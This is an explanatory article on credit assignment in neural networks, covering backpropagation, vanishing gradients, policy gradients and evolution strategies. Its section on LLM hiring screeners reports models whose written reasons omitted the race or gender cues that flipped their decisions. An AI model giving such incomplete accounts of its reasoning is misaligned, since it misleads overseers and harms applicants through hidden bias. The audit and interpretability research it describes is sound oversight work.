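# Credit assignment to the hidden components of neural networks

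## What it means to credit a hidden unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple elements called units. The people who train a network usually specify only the output they want, not what the units deep inside it should compute, but training changes those units too. Credit assignment means working out how much each component contributed to a result, so that training can change it accordingly. This matters for accuracy because a network improves only if the right parts change, and for oversight because two networks can give the same answers for very different reasons.

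### Units, parameters and loss

A unit in a simple layered network multiplies each number arriving from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. If yᵢ is the output of unit i and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, then unit j computes

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ  and  yⱼ = f(xⱼ)

where bⱼ is a constant called the bias and f is usually a curve that squashes the total into a limited range. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training changes them, and afterwards they stay the same from one input to the next. The value yⱼ that a unit takes on a particular input is its activation, which is different for every input.

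Training also needs a number to lower, called the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs:

E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

The sum is over the training examples and the output units, since only output units have a desired value dⱼ. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter or activation, and a training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. "Learning signal" is a broader term for anything that determines how a component should change, whether an exact gradient or an estimate of one.

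A hidden unit is a unit that is neither input nor output, and for which the training data include no target value. The perceptron, an early network, had "feature analysers" between its input and output, but Rumelhart and colleagues did not count them as true hidden units because their input connections were fixed by hand and so they learned nothing.

A small example shows why networks need hidden units. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1 (the "exclusive-or" problem). Suppose also that the inputs connect directly, with weights w₁ and w₂, to an output unit that switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly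 switches on when both inputs are 1.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network can compute exclusive-or with one hidden unit. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit and to the output unit with weight 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with weight −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it switches on. When both are on, the hidden unit lowers the total to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output unit stays off.

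The desired outputs don't require the hidden unit to detect "both inputs on". With its threshold lowered to 0.5, it detects "at least one input on" instead. If it then connects to the output with weight 2, and the two direct weights change from 1 to −1, the output unit's total is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one, and 0 with both. This network has the same loss as the original, but its hidden unit computes something different.

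### Minsky's statement of the problem

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1961) explained the credit-assignment problem using games such as chess and checkers. A game ends in a single result, a win or a loss, after a vast number of internal decisions. The problem is how a learning machine should distribute credit for the result among those decisions. One could divide the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this would work only in machines whose parts contribute more or less independently, such as the perceptron, and that such machines could therefore solve only weak problems.

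Minsky's cautionary example was R. M. Friedberg's program-writing machine, which generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran each one on a small task, and recorded success or failure. Each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same places again. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment for much of the trouble. An instruction is useful only as part of a group, such as a subroutine, so a program's success is poor evidence about any one instruction. Hidden units depend on each other in the same way. The unit that detects "both inputs on" helps the exclusive-or network only while its connection to the output is negative, and does harm if the connection is positive.

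Minsky agreed with Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, that a win or loss alone probably carries too little information for a machine to learn from in a reasonable time. Well before anyone could train a deep network, Newell proposed judging intermediate steps by breaking the task into subgoals and reinforcing each one on its own success or failure.

### Why the single-layer rules stopped at the output

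Working learning rules did exist when Minsky wrote. Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron and Bernard Widrow a similar device called ADALINE, and both, as the science writer Ananthaswamy recounts in *Whose Fault is It Anyway?*, had a single layer of adjustable weights. The rule that Widrow developed with Ted Hoff, also known as the delta rule, changes each weight after each example by

Δwⱼᵢ = η (dⱼ − yⱼ) yᵢ

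where η is a small constant that sets the step size. If an output is too low, the rule raises the weights from every input that was active. An input that was at 0 keeps its weight, since it had no part in the error. The multiplication by yᵢ is a complete method of credit assignment for one layer. With linear units (units that output their total unchanged) it amounts to gradient descent on the squared error, and with small enough steps it finds the best available weights. Rosenblatt's procedure carries a comparable guarantee for any problem that a network can solve without hidden units.

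The formula cannot be applied to a hidden unit, because a hidden unit has no dⱼ. The perceptron's on-off units add another obstacle. Their response is constant except for a jump at the threshold, so a slight change to a hidden weight usually leaves the network's output unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that there was "no equally powerful rule" for networks with hidden units. Some researchers let hidden units develop features without any target, but then nothing external ensures that those features suit the task. Others chose the features by hand.

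Backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed, computes an error signal for each hidden unit from the error signals of the units it feeds. In one test, they used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. They trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, posed as questions such as "Who is Colin's aunt?" Each person had their own input unit and output unit, so nothing in the data marked nationality or generation. After training, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, and another encoded a person's generation. The network also answered the four remaining questions correctly.

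### Which unit and which step

Minsky's chess example mixes two problems. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of learning methods inspired by neuroscience, Etter (2025) separates the question of which moves won the game from the question of which neurons and parameters produced the good moves. The first concerns credit across time, and the second concerns credit across components.

A method can assign credit over time without solving the problem of assigning it among components. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky described with approval, compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. It learned from the difference at every move, so it did not have to wait for the end of the game. Dividing credit among components was fairly easy only because the score was a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features, with no hidden layer.

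Both problems arise in training language models. A language model is a network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text, and repeating. Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the answer. Developers often train these models to raise a reward, a number that scores the result. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training has to divide the credit among hundreds or thousands of tokens, and for each token among all the parameters that helped to produce it. An exact gradient gives the effect of every parameter on the probability of every token, but it doesn't show which tokens made the answer right.

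### Three places to judge a model

The data contain no targets for hidden units, so an overseer (a person or program that judges the model) has to choose where to apply judgement. The overseer of a language model that sorts job applications, for example, has to make this choice.

| Kind of supervision | What the learning signal depends on | For the model that sorts applications |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | Only the final output or result | Did it invite the right candidates? |
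| Process supervision | Intermediate steps that an overseer can read | Are its written reasons sound and relevant? |
| Activation supervision | The network's internal activations | Does its score depend on the applicant's gender? |

Decisions are the easiest thing to collect, but a single decision reveals little. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited language models as hiring screeners by giving them paired applications, with over 24,000 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured male candidates by 1.92 percentage points, while the models from 2024 onwards favoured female candidates or showed no gap. Nobody could find a gap that small by reading individual decisions, since each one may look reasonable.

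A model's stated reasons may omit something that influenced its decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told several commercial and open models to screen résumés without bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The rates were higher for Black than White candidates and for female than male candidates, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Yet keyword searches and a review by another model found no mention of race or gender in the stated reasons. The most direct test used 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged that signal. A review of this kind might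 miss a veiled allusion, but the flipped decisions leave little doubt that the reasons were incomplete.

In one setting, asking the commercial models to reason first removed the measurable racial gap, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. So written reasoning can change a decision and still omit one of its causes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another study of bias in hiring, likewise warns that such explanations can rationalise a biased decision.

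In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue for looking inside the model because an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. This is true of a judge who sees only one decision, but an auditor can test for dependence by running the model again on a matched application, which is how both audits found their gaps. However, matched pairs test only the cues the auditor thought to vary. Karvonen and Marks removed the usual signals from their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, which alone produced racial gaps.

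Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed number and adds the results to get a score for, say, "this applicant is a woman". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes probing as a standard way to find safety-relevant concepts. However, probing needs labelled examples of each concept, so it cannot discover one that nobody has thought to label.

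A high probe score shows that the network represents gender, but not that its decision depends on it. Fel and colleagues therefore separate what a model expresses, in its activations or its output, from what it relies on. On their account, a screener may represent an applicant's gender as long as the applicant's score would stay the same if the gender were different. Testing for reliance requires changing the activations and checking whether the score changes. Karvonen and Marks did this while the models were running. They found the directions in the activations that separated the groups and moved every activation along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell, typically to under 1%, although the résumés had not changed, which is good evidence that the bias depended largely on those directions. Activation supervision makes a measurement of this kind part of the training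 itself.

### Three questions about any learning signal

Whatever an overseer judges, the judgement still has to change the right components in the right way. It can fail at three points, and each failure leaves a different trace.

A hidden component can be credited only if a training signal reaches it. The perceptron's feature analysers received no signal because their connections were fixed. A hidden unit with an on-off response normally receives a gradient of zero. This failure is the easiest to find, because the component's parameters don't change while the rest of the network trains.

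A credit signal that reaches a hidden component must also push it in a useful direction. Friedberg's machine sent credit to every instruction in a successful program, and it did worse than random search. A language model trained on its final answers can have the same problem if the reward strengthens every step of a successful chain of thought, including a mistaken step that happened not to spoil the answer. In such cases the parameters change, but performance improves slowly or not at all.

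Training can succeed completely without the learning signal determining what a hidden component computes. The two exclusive-or networks are a case of underspecification, in which different internal solutions satisfy the training objective equally well. Fel and colleagues trace the problem to the learning signal, which shapes internal features only insofar as they reduce the loss, and so does not distinguish between two features that reduce it equally. For example, a screener trained on past hiring decisions in which every experienced applicant was a man could score experience, gender, or some mixture, and reach the same loss each time. Telling these versions apart requires testing them on applicants who break the pattern, or measuring the components directly, for instance by ablation (removing or replacing an activation to see what changes). A more exact gradient would not help, because the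 loss is the same for all of them.

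## Computing the learning signal with backpropagation

Hidden units have no target values, so backpropagation calculates how each one affects the loss. For each training example, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's total input, using the same derivatives for the units that the hidden unit feeds. This gives an exact gradient for every weight and bias in the network.

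### The backward recursion

The derivation needs only the chain rule of calculus. If a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the rate at which b changes with a times the rate at which c changes with b. If a affects c by several routes, the total rate is the sum of the products for each route.

Let δⱼ stand for ∂E/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the loss E changes with unit j's total input xⱼ. This number is the unit's learning signal. Rumelhart and colleagues began at the output units, where the loss (half the squared error) changes with the output yⱼ at the rate yⱼ − dⱼ. The output in turn changes with the total input at the rate f′(xⱼ), the slope of the unit's function at its current total. For an output unit, then,

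δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) f′(xⱼ)

A hidden unit i affects unit j only through the term wⱼᵢ yᵢ in j's total. If yᵢ rises by a small amount, xⱼ rises by wⱼᵢ times that amount, and the loss changes by δⱼ wⱼᵢ times that amount. Unit i usually feeds several units, so these effects add up to give the gradient at its activation, ∂E/∂yᵢ. Multiplying by unit i's own slope gives its signal:

δᵢ = f′(xᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ

A hidden unit's signal is the weighted sum of the signals of the units it feeds, times its local slope. Once the units in the last hidden layer have their signals, the same formula gives the signals for the layer below, and so on down to the first hidden layer.

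The gradient for a weight follows directly. The weight wⱼᵢ multiplies yᵢ in unit j's total, so

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ yᵢ

and gradient descent changes the weight by −η δⱼ yᵢ. At a linear output unit, where the slope is 1, this is exactly the delta rule. At a hidden unit the formula has the same form, with a computed signal where the delta rule has the difference between desired and actual output.

### Why one backward pass is enough

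A direct way to find a weight's gradient is to change the weight slightly, run the network again and see how the loss changes. This takes one extra run per weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for a single training example. Adding up the effects along every route from a hidden unit to the output would take even more computation. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units and a single output, where each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, a unit in the first hidden layer has 100⁹ routes to the output, or a billion billion.

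The recursion avoids this because routes share their later parts. Each δⱼ already accounts for everything between unit j and the loss, so every unit that feeds j can reuse it. In the ten-layer example, the backward pass above the first hidden layer uses each of about 90,000 connections once. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) states that the backward pass takes computation of the same order as the forward pass, since both grow in proportion to the number of connections.

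This saving requires extra memory, because the formulas use the activations and slopes from the forward pass. The computer has to store these values until the backward pass reaches the layer that needs them, or recompute them then. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that a network with loops has to store the history of every unit's activity. They treated such a network as a layered network with one layer for each time step, so the same weight appears in several layers. They averaged the gradients from all the places where a weight appeared and changed every copy by the same amount.

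Who invented backpropagation is disputed. Cai and Yuan (2020), in *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, trace its basics to control theory in the early 1960s. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* credits Seppo Linnainmaa with describing it first, in a 1970 master's thesis in Finnish, but says he did not influence neural network research. It also says that Paul Werbos developed the method in 1971 but could not get it published until around 1982, the year David Rumelhart reinvented it. The 1986 paper made the method popular and acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. Hinton says he did not invent backpropagation.

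### Two hidden units, worked in full

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one linear output unit, all without biases. The hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their slope is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The input is (1, 1) and the target is 1.

Unit 1 has incoming weights (0.5, 0.5), so its total is 1 and its activation is 1. Unit 2 has incoming weights (−1, 0.5), so its total is −0.5 and its activation is 0. The weights to the output are 2 and 3, so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. The loss is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5.

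The backward pass starts with the output's signal, 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying this signal by each output weight gives a loss gradient of 2 at unit 1's activation and 3 at unit 2's. Unit 1 is on, so the signal passes through to its incoming weights. Unit 2 is off, so its slope is 0 and the gradient for its incoming weights is also 0.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 |
| Loss gradient at the activation | 2 | 3 |
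| Local slope | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for the incoming weights | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient for the weight to the output | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming weights after one step at rate 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | −1 and 0.5 |
| Weight to the output after the step | 1.9 | 3 |

After the step, unit 1's activation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the output is 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. The loss has fallen from 0.5 to ½(0.14)² = 0.0098.

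The gradient at a unit's activation measures how much the loss would change if that activation were slightly different. Raising unit 1's activation by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02, while the same change to unit 2 would raise it by about 0.03. Unit 2 therefore has the larger gradient, even though it added nothing to the output. Attribution scores, which measure how much each unit contributed, can rank the two units in the opposite order.

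The gradient accurately predicts the change in the loss only for small steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted fall in the loss is 0.09 and the actual fall is about 0.086. At 0.1, the predicted fall is 0.9, which is more than the entire loss of 0.5. At 0.3, the step changes both of unit 1's incoming weights to −0.1, which switches the unit off. The output drops to 0 and the loss is 0.5 again. Because both hidden units are now off, every gradient is zero, and the network cannot learn anything more from this example even though its answer is still wrong.

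The signal also does not measure whether a unit represents the right thing. Suppose unit 1 had incoming weights of (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5), so that it copied the first input instead of averaging the two. On the input (1, 1) its activation would still be 1, so the loss, the signal and the change to each weight would be the same as before, and the step would again bring the output to 1.14. The two versions have different activations on an input such as (1, 0), but this training example provides no basis for choosing between them.

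Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann (2015) showed more generally, in *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape*, that when a network has a single output, the gradient at a hidden unit's activation is the product of the error at the output and the unit's total influence on that output. In the example, the error is 1 and the influences are 2 and 3. This product is the only number that backpropagation supplies to a hidden unit for each training example.

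The same authors tested a method called Kickback, which replaces a unit's total influence with its influence on the next layer alone. This removes the need to pass error signals back through the layers. If every unit's influence on the next layer is positive, the simplified signal has the same sign as the true one, so small enough steps are certain to lower the error. Kickback matched backpropagation on two robotics datasets, using networks with up to three hidden layers. These were regression tasks, in which a network predicts quantities, and the method did not yet extend to sorting inputs into many classes.

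### Units that are switched off

A ReLU blocks the learning signal when it is off, even if switching it on would help. If the target in the example were 4 instead of 1, the output of 2 would be too low, and the gradient would be −4 at unit 1's activation and −6 at unit 2's. Raising unit 2's activation would then lower the loss faster than raising unit 1's, but the gradient for unit 2's incoming weights would still be zero because the unit is off.

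This does no harm if the unit fires for other examples. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a ReLU learns only from the inputs that make it fire. Unit 2 fires whenever the first input is less than half the second, so it could learn from the input (0, 1). But if no training input meets this condition, the unit is "dead": it never fires, and its incoming weights never change. In a deeper network, a dead unit can recover if the layers below it change enough to make it fire, but here the inputs are fixed.

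Dead units are easy to find by counting how many training examples switch each unit on. A common remedy is a "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope below zero instead of being flat. With a slope of 0.01, unit 2's incoming weights in the original example would each get a gradient of about 0.03, compared with about 2 for unit 1's. This small gradient could eventually bring the unit back into use.

### What the hidden units of 1986 came to encode

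Rumelhart and colleagues wanted to know whether signals of this kind would produce useful internal features. One of their tasks was to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives evidence about symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot solve the task by adding up evidence from the inputs. They trained a network with two hidden units and one output unit on all 64 possible patterns.

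Training started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. The randomness matters because two hidden units that begin with identical connections and weights always get identical signals, so they never become different. Each weight change used the gradient summed over all 64 patterns. It also included 0.9 times the previous change, a method called momentum that makes steps grow when successive gradients agree. The network learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through the patterns.

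In the solution the network reached, one hidden unit's six incoming weights were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at equal distances from the middle are equal and opposite, so a symmetrical pattern gives the unit a total input of zero before its bias is added. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side contributes a different total, which only its mirror image on the other side can cancel. The second hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed. Both units had negative biases, so they stayed off for symmetrical patterns. Any asymmetrical pattern turned one of them on, which switched off the output. The two hidden units divided the asymmetrical patterns between them, although the training data labelled each pattern only as symmetrical or not.

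The family-tree experiment, with its matching English and Italian families, used more layers. The network had 24 input units for the person in the question and 12 for the relationship, such as "aunt". Each input group fed its own group of six hidden units, and both groups of six fed a central layer of 12. That layer fed another layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Training took 1,500 sweeps.

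Besides the units for nationality and generation, one of the six person units encoded each person's branch of the family. The generation unit had three activity levels (low, middle and high), one for each generation. Most of the other person units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activations. The network could therefore apply what it learned about one family to the other.

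None of the six person units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because each of the 12 relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt is female whoever's aunt she is, so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. One of the six relationship units specialised in predicting the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a word like "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the first person's sex, since the answer would then depend on it. If that is right, what the hidden units encoded depended on which features helped to predict the answers, even for a feature as basic as a person's sex.

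These results should be interpreted cautiously. The Nature paper reported that the network answered the four held-out questions correctly, but Hinton's fuller account describes two training runs from different random weights. One run got all four right and the other got three, so the evidence that the network could generalise consists of eight answers. The researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change to make the weights easier to interpret. This helped, though Hinton noted that it sometimes gave two units nearly the same role. Researchers chose the labels "generation" and "branch" after inspecting the weights. Hinton suggested a more cautious description that lists the people for whom a unit is active.

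Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though a better set exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the procedure's most obvious drawback, but they rarely saw networks get stuck in poor minima, and only when a network had just enough connections for its task. Adding a few more connections opened paths around the barriers.

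The experiments showed that error signals from the output can produce meaningful features, but not when this will happen. Hinton knew of no general theory of how a network should generalise from a set of examples, and could show only that it did so sensibly in particular cases. Forty years later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on the mechanisms inside trained networks. Researchers have mostly described what these mechanisms are, and how and why they form remains largely unexplained.

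### Signals that fade with depth

The family-tree network had only three hidden layers. In a much deeper network, the learning signal, though exact, can become too small to be useful by the time it reaches the first layers. Sepp Hochreiter identified this "vanishing gradient" problem in 1991.

The learning signal can shrink as it moves backward because each step of the recursion multiplies it by a weight and a slope. The 1986 networks used sigmoid units, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activation. This slope is at most 0.25, when y is 0.5. In a chain of ten such units with weights of 1, the signal that reaches the bottom is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of the signal at the top. If the activations are all 0.9, each slope is 0.09, and less than a ten-billionth of the signal reaches the bottom.

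Larger weights can make up for small slopes, but they also push the units' totals towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slopes are even smaller. If the weights more than make up for the slopes, the signal grows. At a factor of 1.5 per layer, it becomes more than 600 million times larger over 50 layers, and training becomes unstable.

A vanishing gradient is still correct, because a slight change to an early weight would make almost no difference to the loss. A large change might make a big difference, but the gradient doesn't measure that. In practice, the later layers learn while the earlier ones stay close to their random starting values. Comparing the size of the gradient across layers shows where the signal fades.

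ReLUs help because their slope is 1 when they are on, so they don't shrink the signal. Residual connections go further by giving the signal a route around each block of layers. If h is the value entering a block and F is the function that the block computes, the block's output is

h + F(h)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose h is a single number. The output then changes with h at the rate 1 + F′(h), where the 1 comes from the direct route. Over ten blocks, the signal is multiplied by (1 + F′₁)(1 + F′₂) … (1 + F′₁₀). This product expands into a sum of 1,024 terms, one for each way of going through some blocks and around the others. The route around all ten contributes exactly 1, however small the slopes inside the blocks are. If each F′ is 0.25, the signal at the bottom is about nine times the signal at the top, compared with about a millionth of it in the plain chain.

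Rumelhart and colleagues already allowed connections to skip layers, but those connections had trainable weights. A residual connection passes the value on unchanged, so its contribution stays at 1.

The direct route doesn't guarantee a useful signal everywhere. If F′ is close to −1 in some block, the signals along the two routes through that block nearly cancel. A block's weights are inside F, so a ReLU that is off there still stops the signal from reaching its own incoming weights, however strong the signal arriving at the block. A clear route also doesn't help when the final answer carries too little information to train a hidden step.

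Normalisation rescales the values passing through a layer to a standard average and spread, either across a batch of training examples or across the units of the layer. A sigmoid unit with a total of 5 has a slope of less than 0.01, while at a total of 1 the slope is about 0.2, so keeping totals near zero lets much more of the signal through. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, however, so a deep chain of sigmoid units with modest weights would still lose most of its signal even with normalisation. In residual networks, an F′ of 0.25 in every block would multiply the signal by about 70,000 over 50 blocks. Rescaling the values that enter each block helps to limit this growth.

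## Estimating the signal when gradients are unavailable

Backpropagation needs the derivative of every operation between a hidden unit and the loss, but some operations have no useful derivative, and others have one that nobody can compute. When a language model samples a token, a slight change to its parameters either doesn't change the choice or switches it to a different token. A game or a human rater returns a score without showing how a slightly different move or answer would change it. Some hardware can run a network forwards but cannot send errors backwards.

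Brains may also lack access to gradients. Backpropagation multiplies error signals by the weights that carried the activations forward, but a synapse (a connection between neurons) carries signals in only one direction. To send errors back, a brain would need a second set of connections with matching weights. This requirement is called the weight transport problem. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, finds little or no physiological evidence that brains learn this way.

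Substitutes for the exact gradient differ in how much they assume about the network. Some need only a score for the final result. Others need an error for each output and a way to send it back through the network. Those that assume the most need exact derivatives everywhere except at one kind of unit. Methods that assume less generally give noisier signals.

### One unit that fires at random

Suppose a unit fires with probability p, where p is the sigmoid function of its total input x. Let a be 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it stays silent, and let R be the reward that follows. A policy gradient is a learning signal that makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. It multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with x. For this unit that rate is a − p, so

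estimate = R (a − p)

This formula requires the unit's firing probability, but not knowledge of how firing leads to reward. Suppose p is 0.5 and the reward is 1 if the unit fires and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then p, which changes with x at the rate p(1 − p) = 0.25. The estimate is 0.5 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, so on average it equals the true rate of 0.25.

Subtracting a fixed reference level from the reward, called a baseline, leaves the mean unchanged because a − p averages zero. The reward minus the baseline is a simple form of advantage, meaning how much better an action did than a reference level. A baseline of 0.5 makes both estimates correct:

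| | Unit fires | Unit stays silent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Estimate without a baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average reward is a common baseline, but it can increase the variance of the gradient estimate. If the unit fires with probability 0.9, the average reward is 0.9 and the true gradient is 0.09. Without a baseline, the estimate is 0.1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't. A baseline of 0.9 changes these estimates to 0.01 and 0.81. Their mean is still 0.09, but the variance is 64 times larger. The best baseline here is 0.1, which makes both estimates 0.09.

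Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In a network of such units, every unit receives the same reward and multiplies it by its own a − p. Training a language model on rewards applies the same principle to tokens.

### Adding noise to many units

When hidden units don't fire at random, node perturbation adds a small random amount to every unit's activation, measures how much the loss changes compared with a noise-free run, and multiplies that change by each unit's own noise. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019) note in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* that this is the same as REINFORCE when the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve).

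Let gⱼ be the true gradient at unit j's activation. The noise added to unit j is cξⱼ, where c is small and the ξ's are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss then changes by about c Σₖ gₖ ξₖ. Multiplying by ξⱼ and dividing by c gives the estimate for unit j:

ĝⱼ = gⱼ ξⱼ² + Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖ ξₖ ξⱼ

Since ξⱼ² averages 1 and each product ξₖ ξⱼ averages 0, the estimate is right on average. On any one trial, however, it includes the effects of all the other units. The variance of ξⱼ² is 2 and the variance of each product is 1, so unit j's expected squared error is 2gⱼ² plus the squared gradients of all the other units. This equals gⱼ² + |g|², where |g|² is the sum of the squared gradients over all N units. Adding up the errors for every unit gives

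expected squared error = (N + 1) |g|²

Averaging over T trials divides the squared error by T. Reducing the error to 10% of the gradient's length means reducing the squared error to 1% of |g|², which takes 100(N + 1) trials. A network with 1,000 hidden units therefore needs about 100,000 trials for a single input.

Changing the units one at a time would give a nearly exact gradient after only 1,001 runs, provided the loss isn't noisy. The advantage of node perturbation is that all the units can vary at once. Each one needs only its own noise and a single number sent to all of them.

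Training can also use rough estimates, because errors partly cancel over many steps, but the steps have to be small. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step from a one-trial estimate gives on average only 1/(N + 2) of the improvement from the exact gradient.

### Why 30 noisy copies can train billions of parameters

Evolution strategies add noise to the parameters instead of the activations. They need only a way to change the parameters and score the result. In the formula above, N becomes the number of parameters, which suggests the method could not train a large language model.

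Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters this way. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add random noise to every parameter in each copy.
2. Score each copy on the training problems, always picking the most probable token so that only the parameters cause differences.
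3. Subtract the average score, which acts as a baseline, and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Average the 30 sets of noise, weighted by these adjusted scores, and move the original parameters a small distance in that direction.

The researchers tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 31.2% to 66.8%. PPO and GRPO, two standard policy-gradient methods, reached at most 55.1%, although the researchers tuned them separately for each model and used a single setting for evolution strategies. Countdown is a narrow test, so this result doesn't establish that evolution strategies are better in general.

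Qiu and colleagues could not explain why 30 copies were enough. They suggested a connection with *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can be as effective as adjusting all of them.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, give a more detailed explanation in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They found that partway through training, nearly all the noisy copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Random noise of a given size lowers the score by a similar amount in almost any direction. Subtracting the average score removes this shared drop, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better.

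With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part of the resulting update is about √(7,000,000,000 / 30), or 15,000, times as large as the useful part, as the perturbation formula predicts. But random movement lowers the score only if the score curves downwards in that direction. In the mathematical model that Dailey and colleagues used, the amount by which this noise lowers the score depends on the total curvature over all directions, divided by the number of copies. A network whose score is flat in billions of directions and sharply curved in only a few can therefore undergo a lot of random movement without its score falling much. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites evidence that a small number of directions dominate in fine-tuning. In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step stopped growing at about 30 copies.

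The size of the noise still matters. A model's score can jump when tiny parameter changes flip individual answers. When Dailey and colleagues used less noise, more copies beat the original model, but training progressed more slowly because these jumps hid the differences between good and bad directions. Too much noise also slowed training, because a copy's score was then a poor predictor of the effect of a small step in the same direction.

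At least for language, small populations seem to work only when training starts from a capable model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that larger pretrained models need fewer copies. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch required large populations, and they used up to 1,048,576 copies. Their network used only 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradients hard to use. It slightly outperformed a standard network trained with backpropagation, though the two differed in architecture as well as training method.

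To make such populations practical, Sarkar and colleagues built the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version stores 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This makes the noise less varied, but Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that at this width it adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate, assuming the score responds linearly to small changes.

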